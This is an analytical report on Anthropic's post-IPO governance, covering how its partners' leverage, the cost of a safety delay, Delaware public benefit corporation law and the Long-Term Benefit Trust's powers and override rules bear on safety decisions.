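Amazon and Google hold shares that carry no vote except where the law requires one, so they can't use them to elect directors or support a campaign against the board. Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding it Up*), but that holding gives it less say in a routine shareholder vote than a single Class A share would.

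But the partners supply things Anthropic needs, including chips, sales channels and further funding, which gives them bargaining power whatever class of shares they own. If Google thought a delay would hurt revenue, it could privately remind management of the funding targets, and outsiders might never learn of it. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the prospectus defines major holders and related parties by their voting shares, so Anthropic's largest business relationships fall outside the sections meant to disclose such ties.

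In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic and decided that neither qualified for a full merger investigation. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of both partnerships and of Microsoft's with OpenAI. They warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. Both reviews came before the far larger 2026 contracts.

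### A six-month delay

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model at the end of 2026, its safety researchers ask for six more months of testing, and the directors agree. If the first year's payments are spread evenly, the company would owe suppliers about $35 billion over those six months, whether or not it released the model. Its other costs, excluding share-based pay and charitable charges, would be about $9 billion at the third quarter's rate. The table compares these costs with several levels of revenue, starting from the third quarter's $17 billion.

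| Revenue during the delay | Six-month revenue | Shortfall | Share of September cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays flat | $34 billion | $11 billion | 8% |
| Falls by a quarter | $25.5 billion | $19 billion | 14% |
| Falls by half | $17 billion | $28 billion | 21% |
| Stops entirely | $0 | $45 billion | 34% |

Anthropic could lose every customer for six months and still have about two-thirds of its cash. Flat revenue is itself a cautious assumption, because the October run rate was almost a fifth above the third quarter's pace.

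The fixed payments make a delay much more expensive. If Anthropic paid only for the compute it used, a $17 billion fall in revenue would also cut its compute bill by about $10 billion, at the third quarter's ratio of compute costs to revenue. In this example, the payments are fixed, so it saves nothing on compute. Cancelling the SpaceX contracts would help little, because most of the savings would come after the six months were over.

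Anthropic might still meet Google's targets despite the delay, because they are measured over a full year. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion. If it earned $17 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and half that in each of the next two quarters, its revenue over the year to June 2027 would still be about $51 billion. The targets may rise faster than that. Even if Google deferred the remaining money, Anthropic could still pay its bills for the six months, though it would lose a source of future funding.

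### How much room the company has

Some of the $81.3 billion raised in the listing went to existing shareholders, but if they sold only the 24 million shares they had planned to, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees. Together with the cash it already held and the $26 billion private sale, that would give it well over $200 billion. Losing half its revenue for six months would use up roughly an eighth of that total.

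Suppliers also compete for Anthropic's business. The news site Forkast lists Amazon, Google, SpaceX, AMD, Microsoft and Volta Infra as sources of Anthropic's computing capacity. Anthropic manages its different chips as a single pool, so it can shift at least some work between them. Some suppliers would also have trouble replacing Anthropic's business. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that its contracts are worth about 63% of SpaceX's annual revenue and at least 39% of Broadcom's. Broadcom is also exposed through a $63 billion vehicle that will buy its chips and lease them to Anthropic. It has promised to support the chips' resale value, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). These companies would probably rather renegotiate than push Anthropic into default.

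But competition helps Anthropic most before it signs a contract. It can't easily escape its minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the suppliers that depend on it least as a customer. By the same estimates, its contracts are worth 4.1%, 1.5% and 2.1% of their revenue respectively. Amazon still has a strong reason to be patient, because its stake in Anthropic is worth more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. The stake also gives Amazon a reason to oppose any delay that would lower Anthropic's share price.

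A delay later in the decade would cost more. At the average rate for late 2027 to 2030, six months of compute payments would come to about $59 billion, compared with $35 billion in the first year.

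## What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic could afford a six-month delay, but its directors also need the legal right to choose one. Directors of an American company follow the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, which for Anthropic, as for most large American companies, is Delaware. Delaware introduced the PBC in 2013, and its rules for PBCs are in eight short sections of its corporate code (361 to 368). On matters those sections don't cover, a PBC follows the same law as any other Delaware company.

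### The purpose and the balance

A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Reducing harm therefore qualifies, which suits a company founded to make AI safer.

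Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the Trust. The purpose doesn't mention safety, although "responsibly" presumably covers it. Because the purpose includes both developing AI and doing so responsibly, a director could cite it as a reason to release a useful model sooner or to hold a dangerous one back.

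Section 365 requires the board to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, but it doesn't assign them weights or put any of them first. One board could accept almost any financial cost for the sake of safety while another accepted very little, and both could claim to have balanced the three interests.

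The people materially affected by an AI developer could include customers, workers whose jobs AI replaces, victims of misuse and, if Amodei is right about the risks, everyone alive. Their interests conflict, since a patient waiting for a new drug may want AI progress to speed up, while someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks may want it to slow down. Directors can nearly always find some group that benefits from a decision they want to justify.

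### How the law protects directors

A PBC director meets the fiduciary duties owed to shareholders and the company when making a balancing decision if the director is informed, has no conflict of interest, and does not choose something so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call this protection a safe harbour. The last test is very lenient, since a decision passes if even one sensible person would approve it.

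Suppose Anthropic's safety researchers ask for six more months to test a model, and the directors read their report and ask what the delay would cost. The safe harbour protects the directors equally well whether they agree to wait or release the model the next morning. Other laws might still make the company liable for harm the model causes, but a shareholder would find it very hard to show that the directors had failed to balance competing interests.

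Owning stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions. Dario Amodei's estimated fortune rose by more than $8 billion around the IPO, but that alone wouldn't disqualify him from voting on a delay that might lower the share price. The rule makes sense because most directors own shares and investors usually want them to. But it also means the law doesn't cover one of the main ways a listing could influence a safety decision, which is through the value of directors' own shares.

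Directors would also rarely have to pay damages for getting the balance wrong. Delaware companies can exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

### Selling the company

PBC status makes the clearest difference when somebody wants to buy the company. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control, they must seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders. Lawyers call this the *Revlon* duty, after a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court ruling involving the cosmetics company.

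Stavros Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's offer, even if they distrusted him with a public forum. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation. The directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh what Musk might do with the forum against the price.

The example slightly overstates how constrained an ordinary board is. The *Revlon* duty applies once directors have decided to sell, and Delaware courts have sometimes let boards refuse an unwanted bid. But those boards usually argue that the bid is too low, which is hard to do when their own advisers have valued the company at much less than the offer.

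Until July 2026, no Delaware court had decided in writing whether the *Revlon* duty applied to PBCs. The question arose in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. The law firm Reed Smith reports that MPower ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its largest lenders then gained control through a financing deal. According to another firm, Morrison Foerster, the plaintiffs argued that the committee of directors examining the deal had breached its duties, even though its members were independent.

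Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to overcome the safe harbour. Cooley (2026) explains that he refused to review the decision under a standard built around maximising the price, because section 365 requires PBC directors to balance other interests too. He left open whether courts should examine the sale of a PBC more closely than its everyday decisions. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* reports that he also suggested the committee's process would have survived closer scrutiny.

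Anthropic's directors now have good reason to think they could reject the highest bidder if they considered that bidder reckless. But the ruling comes from a trial court, and Delaware's Supreme Court could disagree. The ruling also doesn't settle how a court would treat a shareholder's complaint that directors had neglected the public, which matters more for safety.

The facts of the case are less reassuring than the principle, because PBC law protected MPower's directors when they handed control to lenders during a cash shortage. Anthropic may come to owe Broadcom tens of billions of dollars. If Anthropic ran out of money, its directors could probably make a similar deal and rely on the same protection.

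### Who can sue

Under Section 367, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. For a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the minimum.

The listing therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $19 billion, so only its largest holders could have sued on their own. At the end of the first day of trading, 2% was worth $35 billion, but shares worth $2 million, or one part in 875,000 of the company, were enough.

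The number of shares this takes depends on the price. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares and gave its banks an option on about 124 million more. If the banks used their full option, the $81.3 billion raised comes to roughly $86 a share, and a plaintiff would need about 23,300 shares. If they didn't use it, the price was about $99 a share, and a plaintiff would need about 20,300.

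Even the lower minimum is stricter than the rule at an ordinary company, where shareholders need no minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, according to H2O, an online legal casebook. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and any money recovered goes to the company. Before 2020, section 367 was headed "Derivative suits", but its current wording applies the minimum to any lawsuit to enforce the balancing requirement.

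A charity worried about AI could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue under section 367 if it thought the board was neglecting safety. It would have to buy the stock in advance, because Delaware generally requires a shareholder suing on a company's behalf to have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. A hedge fund that thought the board was too cautious could use the same section, and that complaint is likely to interest far more investors. Amazon and Google also appear to qualify, because the section counts shares rather than votes.

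To overcome the safe harbour, either kind of plaintiff would then need evidence of how the directors made their decision. The law firm Akerman notes that the judge in *Drakes Landing* repeatedly pointed to the plaintiffs' failure to obtain company records. In 2025 Delaware limited most shareholder inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Akerman advises PBC boards to record their balancing in the minutes. A plaintiff may therefore have to rely largely on evidence the board prepared with a lawsuit in mind.

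The same 2025 law rewrote section 144, which protects some transactions in which directors or controlling shareholders have a personal interest. Richards Layton's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* reports that *Drakes Landing* also gave guidance on that protection. The protection could matter if Anthropic made a deal with its founders, but it has little to do with when the company releases a model.

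Humanity, the intended beneficiary of Anthropic's purpose, can't enforce it. Under section 365, directors don't owe someone a duty just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with Claude might have a claim against Anthropic under another law, but couldn't sue its directors for failing to benefit humanity. The PBC sections give state attorneys general no role either, although they can sue a charity's directors. Even the Trust probably couldn't sue, because its single Class T share has no economic rights and is far below the minimum shareholding required, so it would have to replace directors instead.

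### The report to shareholders

At least once every two years, a PBC must tell its shareholders how it has promoted its purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and its own assessment of whether the company succeeded. The law doesn't require an outside auditor or publication, though a company's charter can require independent certification and public access.

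Anthropic has gone beyond the legal minimum by publishing its report and promising a new one every year. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides the company's purpose into five goals. Two are solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safe development a universal practice backed by law. The other three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. The report ends with a commentary from the Trust, which gives readers at least one view from outside management.

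These goals can conflict. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page says success on the third includes democracies holding the lead in AI. A board could use that goal to argue for speed and the first to argue for delay. Daniela Amodei's foreword to the report gives examples such as Claude designing proteins and helping teams respond to Ebola. These benefits are real, but they come from people using Claude, so they tend to grow with sales and don't show whether Anthropic would give up revenue to prevent harm.

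The Associated Press story also noted that a public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor, added that people in Silicon Valley who are convinced they are helping humanity may not even ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. Gadinis is more hopeful and expects a listed Anthropic to reveal much more, partly because investors will keep asking questions and the company will want their trust. But investors mostly ask about things that affect the value of their shares, so they may learn a lot about Anthropic's legal risks and little about harms to other people.

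### The vote to adopt or drop the status

Delaware used to make it difficult for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Either change generally required approval from the holders of two-thirds of the voting shares (Association of American Law Schools, 2021, appendix). When a company became a PBC, shareholders could also get appraisal rights, which let them ask a court to set a fair price for their shares and have the company pay it.

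In 2020 Delaware repealed the special voting rule and the appraisal right that went with it. A company can now adopt or drop the status the way it makes most other charter changes. Its board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it. The repeal made the status more attractive to established companies such as the software maker Veeva, which converted in 2021, but also easier to abandon.

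Anthropic was a PBC under its earliest charter, from 2021, so it never had to hold a vote to become one. Under the statute alone, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would be enough to approve dropping the status. But the board would have to propose the change first, and the Trust elects most of the board. If those directors refused, neither the founders nor even a unanimous group of outside shareholders could end the status.

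Anthropic's own documents may require more than Delaware law does. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's governance structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

The company could also keep the status and rewrite its purpose, as it has done before. The first charter had a phrase about improving humanity, and Willison found that every later one up to 2024 instead referred to humanity's long-term benefit. This brought the purpose closer to the founders' concern about AI risk. A future board and shareholder majority could move it away from that concern, since the law requires only that a PBC name some specific public benefit.

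### Permission and obligation

The directors of an ordinary company could also delay a model on the grounds that an accident would ruin its reputation. PBC status matters most when directors can't honestly argue that caution will eventually benefit shareholders. The table covers decisions that no other law forbids, made by informed directors with no conflict of interest.

| Decision | Ordinary company | PBC |
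| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay a model to protect the company's reputation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delay a model purely for the public's sake, at a lasting cost to shareholders | Doubtful | Allowed |
| Release a model despite safety researchers' doubts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sell control to a safer buyer for less than the best price | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Sell control to the highest bidder despite safety doubts | Allowed, and usually required | Allowed |

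PBC status permits costly safety decisions but rarely requires them. Morley and colleagues, writing as Anthropic's own lawyers, likewise say the PBC form "allows" the board to pursue shareholders' interests and the mission together.

Supporters can reply that permission is what directors under pressure need. The safe harbour gives them much less to fear from a shareholder lawsuit. It also means they can't tell safety researchers that the law requires them to put shareholders first. *Developments in the Law*, a survey of AI in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as giving their boards unusually wide discretion to counterbalance the pressure for profit.

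Anthropic has already used its freedom to spend shareholders' money on the public. In October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval, according to *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). That stake would be worth about $88 billion at the company's market value on its first day of trading. The directors of an ordinary company would have struggled to justify a gift of that size.

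The fund is weaker evidence about safety, because paying for it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything. The board may add another 2% of the shares to it each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline, so someone who cares about the fund's work has a reason to favour growth.

PBC law gives a company the discretion to be cautious, but it doesn't require the company to stay cautious. Kreps wondered whether competition, including from open Chinese models that will answer almost anything, might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their guardrails. Investors have a different complaint about the same discretion. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that both companies have an unusual built-in conflict, because they raise money from people who want profits and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice.

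The law leaves directors to decide how to balance safety and profit. PBC status is valuable to a board that already wants to be careful, particularly if someone offers to buy the company, but has very little effect on a board that doesn't.

### What Anthropic's charter adds

Anthropic's main addition to what the statute requires is a different way of choosing directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, before the listing. The charter let the Trust fill four of the seven board seats, one of which was then empty. The company also had to notify the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gave the trustees time to act through the directors they had elected. Nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent.

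Anthropic's November filing described further changes for the IPO, including the founders' Class F share, but the Trust kept its power to elect a majority of the board. The company's public benefit purpose was essentially the same, and it still didn't rank safety above the other interests directors must balance.

Delaware law would have let Anthropic's charter treat a director's failure to balance competing interests as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. Morley and colleagues describe no such provision. They present the Trust as Anthropic's main innovation, so the company relies more on choosing the right directors than on punishing them for bad decisions.

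That only works if the important decisions reach the directors. Section 365 places the balancing duty on the board. But Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If executives make that decision themselves, the directors may not consider it until customers are already using the model.

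## How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Delaware law lets Anthropic's directors decide how much profit to give up for safety, so it matters a lot who chooses them. The founders planned for this in the company's first investment documents, in 2021, which provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design, and Anthropic announced the finished version as the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company called it an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others.

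### A purpose instead of beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which serve a goal instead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the same public benefit purpose as Anthropic, and it holds the Class T share to pursue that purpose through the board.

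Five trustees decide how to use the share. They own no Anthropic stock, so they don't gain or lose money when its price moves. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen new members since. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, compare this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors pick their successors. Terms last one year, so the trustees regularly reconsider each other. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that trustees can renew their terms without limit.

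When a trust chooses its own members, investors can't take it over by buying shares. But it could also drift away from its purpose, because nobody outside it has to approve its choices. Anthropic keeps some influence because the trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about new members, though they don't have to follow the advice.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so Delaware law lets the trust's founding document name other people who can. Morley and colleagues list the company and groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough, but they don't give figures. They mention nobody who represents the public. If the trustees became careless about safety, the company and these shareholders would have the clearest right to sue, but they would also have the most to gain from the carelessness. They could also sue trustees they considered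 too cautious, but they would have to show that the trustees had broken the Trust's rules, which require trustees to consider the public as well as shareholders.

### From one seat in five to four in seven

The Trust gained the power to elect Anthropic's five directors in stages, first one, then two, then three. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more once its products affect many people. The delay also gave Anthropic time to fix mistakes in the Trust's design. In 2023, Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years.

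Anthropic's fundraising brought that date forward. The charter set the last stage for 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from Delaware in 2024, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, on his blog AI Lab Watch, gives July 2024 as the date for the second seat and November 2024 for the third. The board must therefore have declared the $6 billion target met by about March 2024. In this respect, growth strengthened the safety structure by giving the Trust the right to a majority two and a half years before the deadline.

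A new charter in February 2026 gave the Trust the right to elect four of the board's seven directors, a majority, though the Trust had not necessarily elected all four.

The Trust was due to choose its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the choice until May 2024. The Trust chose Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. By then the Trust had been entitled to three seats for half a year and had filled two. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, joined in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement didn't say who had appointed him, but loops concluded by elimination that it must have been the Trust. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the Trust's fourth appointee that April.

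With Narasimhan's appointment, the Trust had chosen a majority of the sitting directors for the first time, 17 months after it gained the right to do so. That majority ended less than seven weeks later, when Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. loops found the seat still empty in October. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others: Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

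Under the charter Anthropic adopted in September, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the three Trust directors had disagreed with the other three about a risky model, Dario Amodei could have settled the matter. Nothing suggests the board ever split this way. Still, by not filling its own seat, the Trust left itself without a majority for months while the company prepared to go public.

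### Who the trustees have been

The Trust has had trouble keeping its own seats filled too.

| Trustee | Main background | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | – |
| Jason Matheny | Security and policy research | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global health and development | 2023 | By October 2026 |
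| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | July 2026 | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | – |

Nobody replaced Matheny or Christiano until Fontaine arrived in June 2025, so the Trust had at most three of its five members for 14 months. At least one seat was empty from December 2023 to January 2026. In October 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Stubbs had filled one of two vacancies. The other was still open when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

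Suitable trustees are scarce, so these gaps don't prove that the existing ones neglected their work. A trustee needs to understand the subject, have no financial interest in Anthropic and be willing to take responsibility for a body with an uncertain role. But three trustees can more easily miss something than five, and finding replacements took far longer than Anthropic's search for the entire original group.

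Cuéllar's departure raises a different concern. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that the former California Supreme Court justice had joined the Trust. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. The move wasn't necessarily improper, and Anthropic presumably wanted him for his experience. But the ban on owning shares protects a trustee's independence only if the trustee doesn't expect to work for the company soon, because someone hoping for a senior job there has a reason not to annoy its executives. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce the problem.

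The turnover has also changed the trustees' expertise. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and is one of the best-known technical researchers in AI safety. Nobody with a comparable record has joined since he left. The four trustees serving in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. The prospectus cover overstates this group's knowledge of AI safety by still listing it first among their areas of expertise, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise.

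These choices are defensible. The trustees' main job is to pick good directors, which doesn't require being able to find dangerous behaviour in a model. Anthropic (2026) pointed to Bernanke's research on financial crises and his leadership of the central bank during one. That experience is relevant to a company whose mistakes could harm people who never dealt with it. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence, so he is better placed than most outsiders to follow a technical argument.

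The directors the Trust chose have a similar limitation. Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are all experienced executives or officials, but none made a career in AI safety research. Narasimhan's experience may be the most useful of the four, because his industry must test its products for years before selling them. KSL reports that he and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing. If a safety researcher brought the two an alarming result, they would have to rely on others to judge whether it was sound. The obvious people to ask work for Anthropic, and some would have spent months building the model in question. Having a technical researcher among the trustees or directors would greatly reduce this problem.

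### What the trustees can do between elections

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or setting strategy. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it wrote that it expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range issues rather than ordinary commercial decisions. The trustees have some other powers that could help them deal with such events and issues.

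Under an agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, trustees may request whatever information or resources they reasonably need for the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer data or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This is probably the trustees' most valuable power apart from electing directors, since they can't react to a danger they don't know about. They could also use it to pay for technical advice they lack. But they need to know what to ask for, which is another reason to have a safety researcher among them.

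Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. AI Lab Watch found that, from July 2024, the charter required five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. That gives the trustees very little time to act through the board unless the directors already agree with them.

The charter provisions that Stein-Perlman and loops describe give the Trust notice of important decisions but don't require its consent. Some accounts describe the Trust as more powerful. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says it can block such decisions. This may refer to its influence through the directors, or to a veto in a document that Anthropic hadn't published.

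The trustees also advise management on major decisions, particularly about AI's risks and its effects on society. They can reportedly request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and have a say in who conducts them. They were also reportedly involved in the limited release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. If so, executives consult them about important models. But Anthropic's leaders chose to limit that release themselves, so we can't learn from this case what would have happened if the trustees had wanted limits and the executives had not.

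The trustees would have to work through the board to stop a release. If executives planned to release a model on Friday that worried the trustees, the trustees could call the chief executive or ask their directors to demand a board meeting. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. Each step takes time, so customers might be using the model before the trustees had finished. The Trust is better suited to a slow disagreement, such as a company gradually spending less on safety over two years, than to a single release. It could also influence a release indirectly if executives knew they might later lose their jobs for ignoring the trustees.

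### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

The Trust's rules have always allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. In 2024, Stein-Perlman argued on AI Lab Watch that this could make the Trust powerless. Anthropic had said only that the required "supermajorities" would grow over time. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the threshold was 60% of the votes or 95%, or how many votes Amazon and Google had. If a few investors could easily reach it, they could abolish the Trust or limit its powers whenever it did something they disliked.

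Such a power could matter even if investors never used it, because trustees who knew about it might avoid provoking them. Stein-Perlman also argued that Anthropic could have published a percentage with almost no downside, so its silence suggested that the real terms would look bad.

A commenter on the post was pessimistic for a more general reason, arguing that few boards and governance structures work well in extreme cases, so outsiders should assume Anthropic's won't either until they see good evidence that it will. That seems a sensible starting point, and the long vacancies give little reason to abandon it. But better override rules would not address this concern, because it is about how people use their powers.

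Stein-Perlman obtained the charter, which contained the missing numbers. Shareholders could meet the threshold for changing the Trust's powers in either of two ways. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of each: the founders' voting shares, the Series A shares and the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
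| One combined vote | 75% of general voting power | 85% of general voting power |

Investors in private companies usually receive preferred shares. Neither route counted non-voting preferred shares or the Class T share, so the original worry about Amazon and Google is weaker to the extent that they held non-voting shares.

The first route always required the founders' agreement and half the Series A shares, which Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic's other first backers had bought, so later investors couldn't use it by themselves to remove the Trust. After November 2025, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block a change made through the second route. The rule would have been easiest to use when founders and investors agreed. That is less worrying than investors acting alone, but it still leaves the Trust exposed in a dispute with the founders.

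The charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve any change to the sections about the Trust. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so any two could block a change. The Trust had chosen two directors by May 2025. If both opposed an amendment to remove the Trust's powers, shareholders with 85% of the votes still couldn't have passed it.

Stein-Perlman called the absence of anything terrible in the charter "a small positive update" but said most of his concerns remained. The charter also counts against his inference from Anthropic's silence, because the terms the company had kept quiet about turned out to be fairly strong, at least from late 2025. Anthropic may have been secretive out of habit or on legal advice, but either would be a poor reason for a company that asks the public to rely on the arrangement.

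### What Anthropic and its lawyers reply

Morley and colleagues call the override a "failsafe" that protects shareholders against the trustees' actions. Anthropic defends it by arguing that people rarely get a new institution right on the first attempt. The company expected the trustees to agree on most changes with either the board or the other shareholders, and the override was a backup if that failed. It would get harder to use as Anthropic learned more about how the Trust worked and its AI became more dangerous.

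Some override is defensible because, without one, a handful of people who choose their own successors could permanently control most of a trillion-dollar company's board. Trustees can be wrong, lose interest or fall out with each other. Even Stein-Perlman didn't argue for giving them as much power as possible, and he thought it might be right to let another group step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate. He objected to the secrecy. The need for an override doesn't justify that secrecy, because shareholders would be just as well protected if the rules were public.

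Stein-Perlman also worried that the company and some shareholders could use their power to enforce the Trust's terms to subvert it. This is probably less serious than it looks, because somebody must be able to enforce a purpose trust, and the right to make trustees follow the rules is different from the right to change them. How much it matters depends on how precisely the trust agreement defines the trustees' duties. If it mostly requires them to balance competing interests responsibly, a hostile shareholder would find it hard to prove a breach, though defending the case could still take up much of the trustees' time.

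The more important uncertainty is how shareholders could amend the trust agreement itself. Morley and colleagues write that the agreement, the charter and other key contracts all use "a single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments that could weaken the Trust. If so, the 75% and 85% thresholds probably applied to the agreement as well. But they don't mention board approval when they describe the shareholder override. Perhaps only changes to the charter needed board approval, and a large majority of shareholders could have rewritten the trust agreement without it, for example to change who the trustees were.

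Loops reached a similar conclusion from the September 2026 charter. Shareholders couldn't override the Trust by converting the Class T share, because conversion required the Trust's consent, and Loops found no other clause that let them overrule it. The override mechanism therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

### Who can overrule it after the listing

The listing reportedly changed the override so that founders and employees acting together can now overrule the Trust. The prospectus describes a new Class E share for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on only a few matters. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections, so employees presumably take part in an override through this share. The founders have their own block of votes through the Class F share.

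This largely addresses the concern that profit-seeking investors would dismiss trustees who got in their way. Even an investment fund that bought every Class A share on the market could not dismiss them without the founders.

The new arrangement is less reassuring for anyone who wants the Trust to restrain the founders. They run the company and already hold a majority of the general vote. If they fell out with the trustees over a release, only their own staff would remain as an obstacle to removing the Trust's powers. That obstacle could be a real one, because many employees joined Anthropic out of worry about AI, and they know far more about the models than outside shareholders do. But they also depend on the founders for their jobs, and a large part of their wealth may be in Anthropic's stock. They would be most likely to defend the Trust in a dispute that was plainly about safety, and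 less likely to if the founders could present the trustees as incompetent or out of touch.

The founders also have influence over one of the Trust's four board seats. According to the Associated Press, the Trust elects three directors on its own and nominates a fourth, but it can't appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The AP expected the founders to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on it. She can do so because Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirement that independent directors handle nominations. The exemption applies to controlled companies, and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust can elect most of the board.

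As a result, neither side can choose a majority alone. The founders' votes decide three seats, the Trust decides three, and the seventh director needs the support of both. Even if the trustees replaced their three directors with people determined to stop a release, those directors would need one more vote. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, has likewise warned that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board. The Trust's three directors could still put pressure on management by asking awkward questions, insisting that the minutes record their objections, or resigning in public. The founders can't fill the seventh seat with an ally unless the Trust nominates that person.

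The prospectus also covers what happens if the Class T share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This is a weak substitute for the Trust, because the purpose lets directors strike almost any balance they like, while the Trust exists to choose people who will strike a good one.

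### What outsiders still can't check

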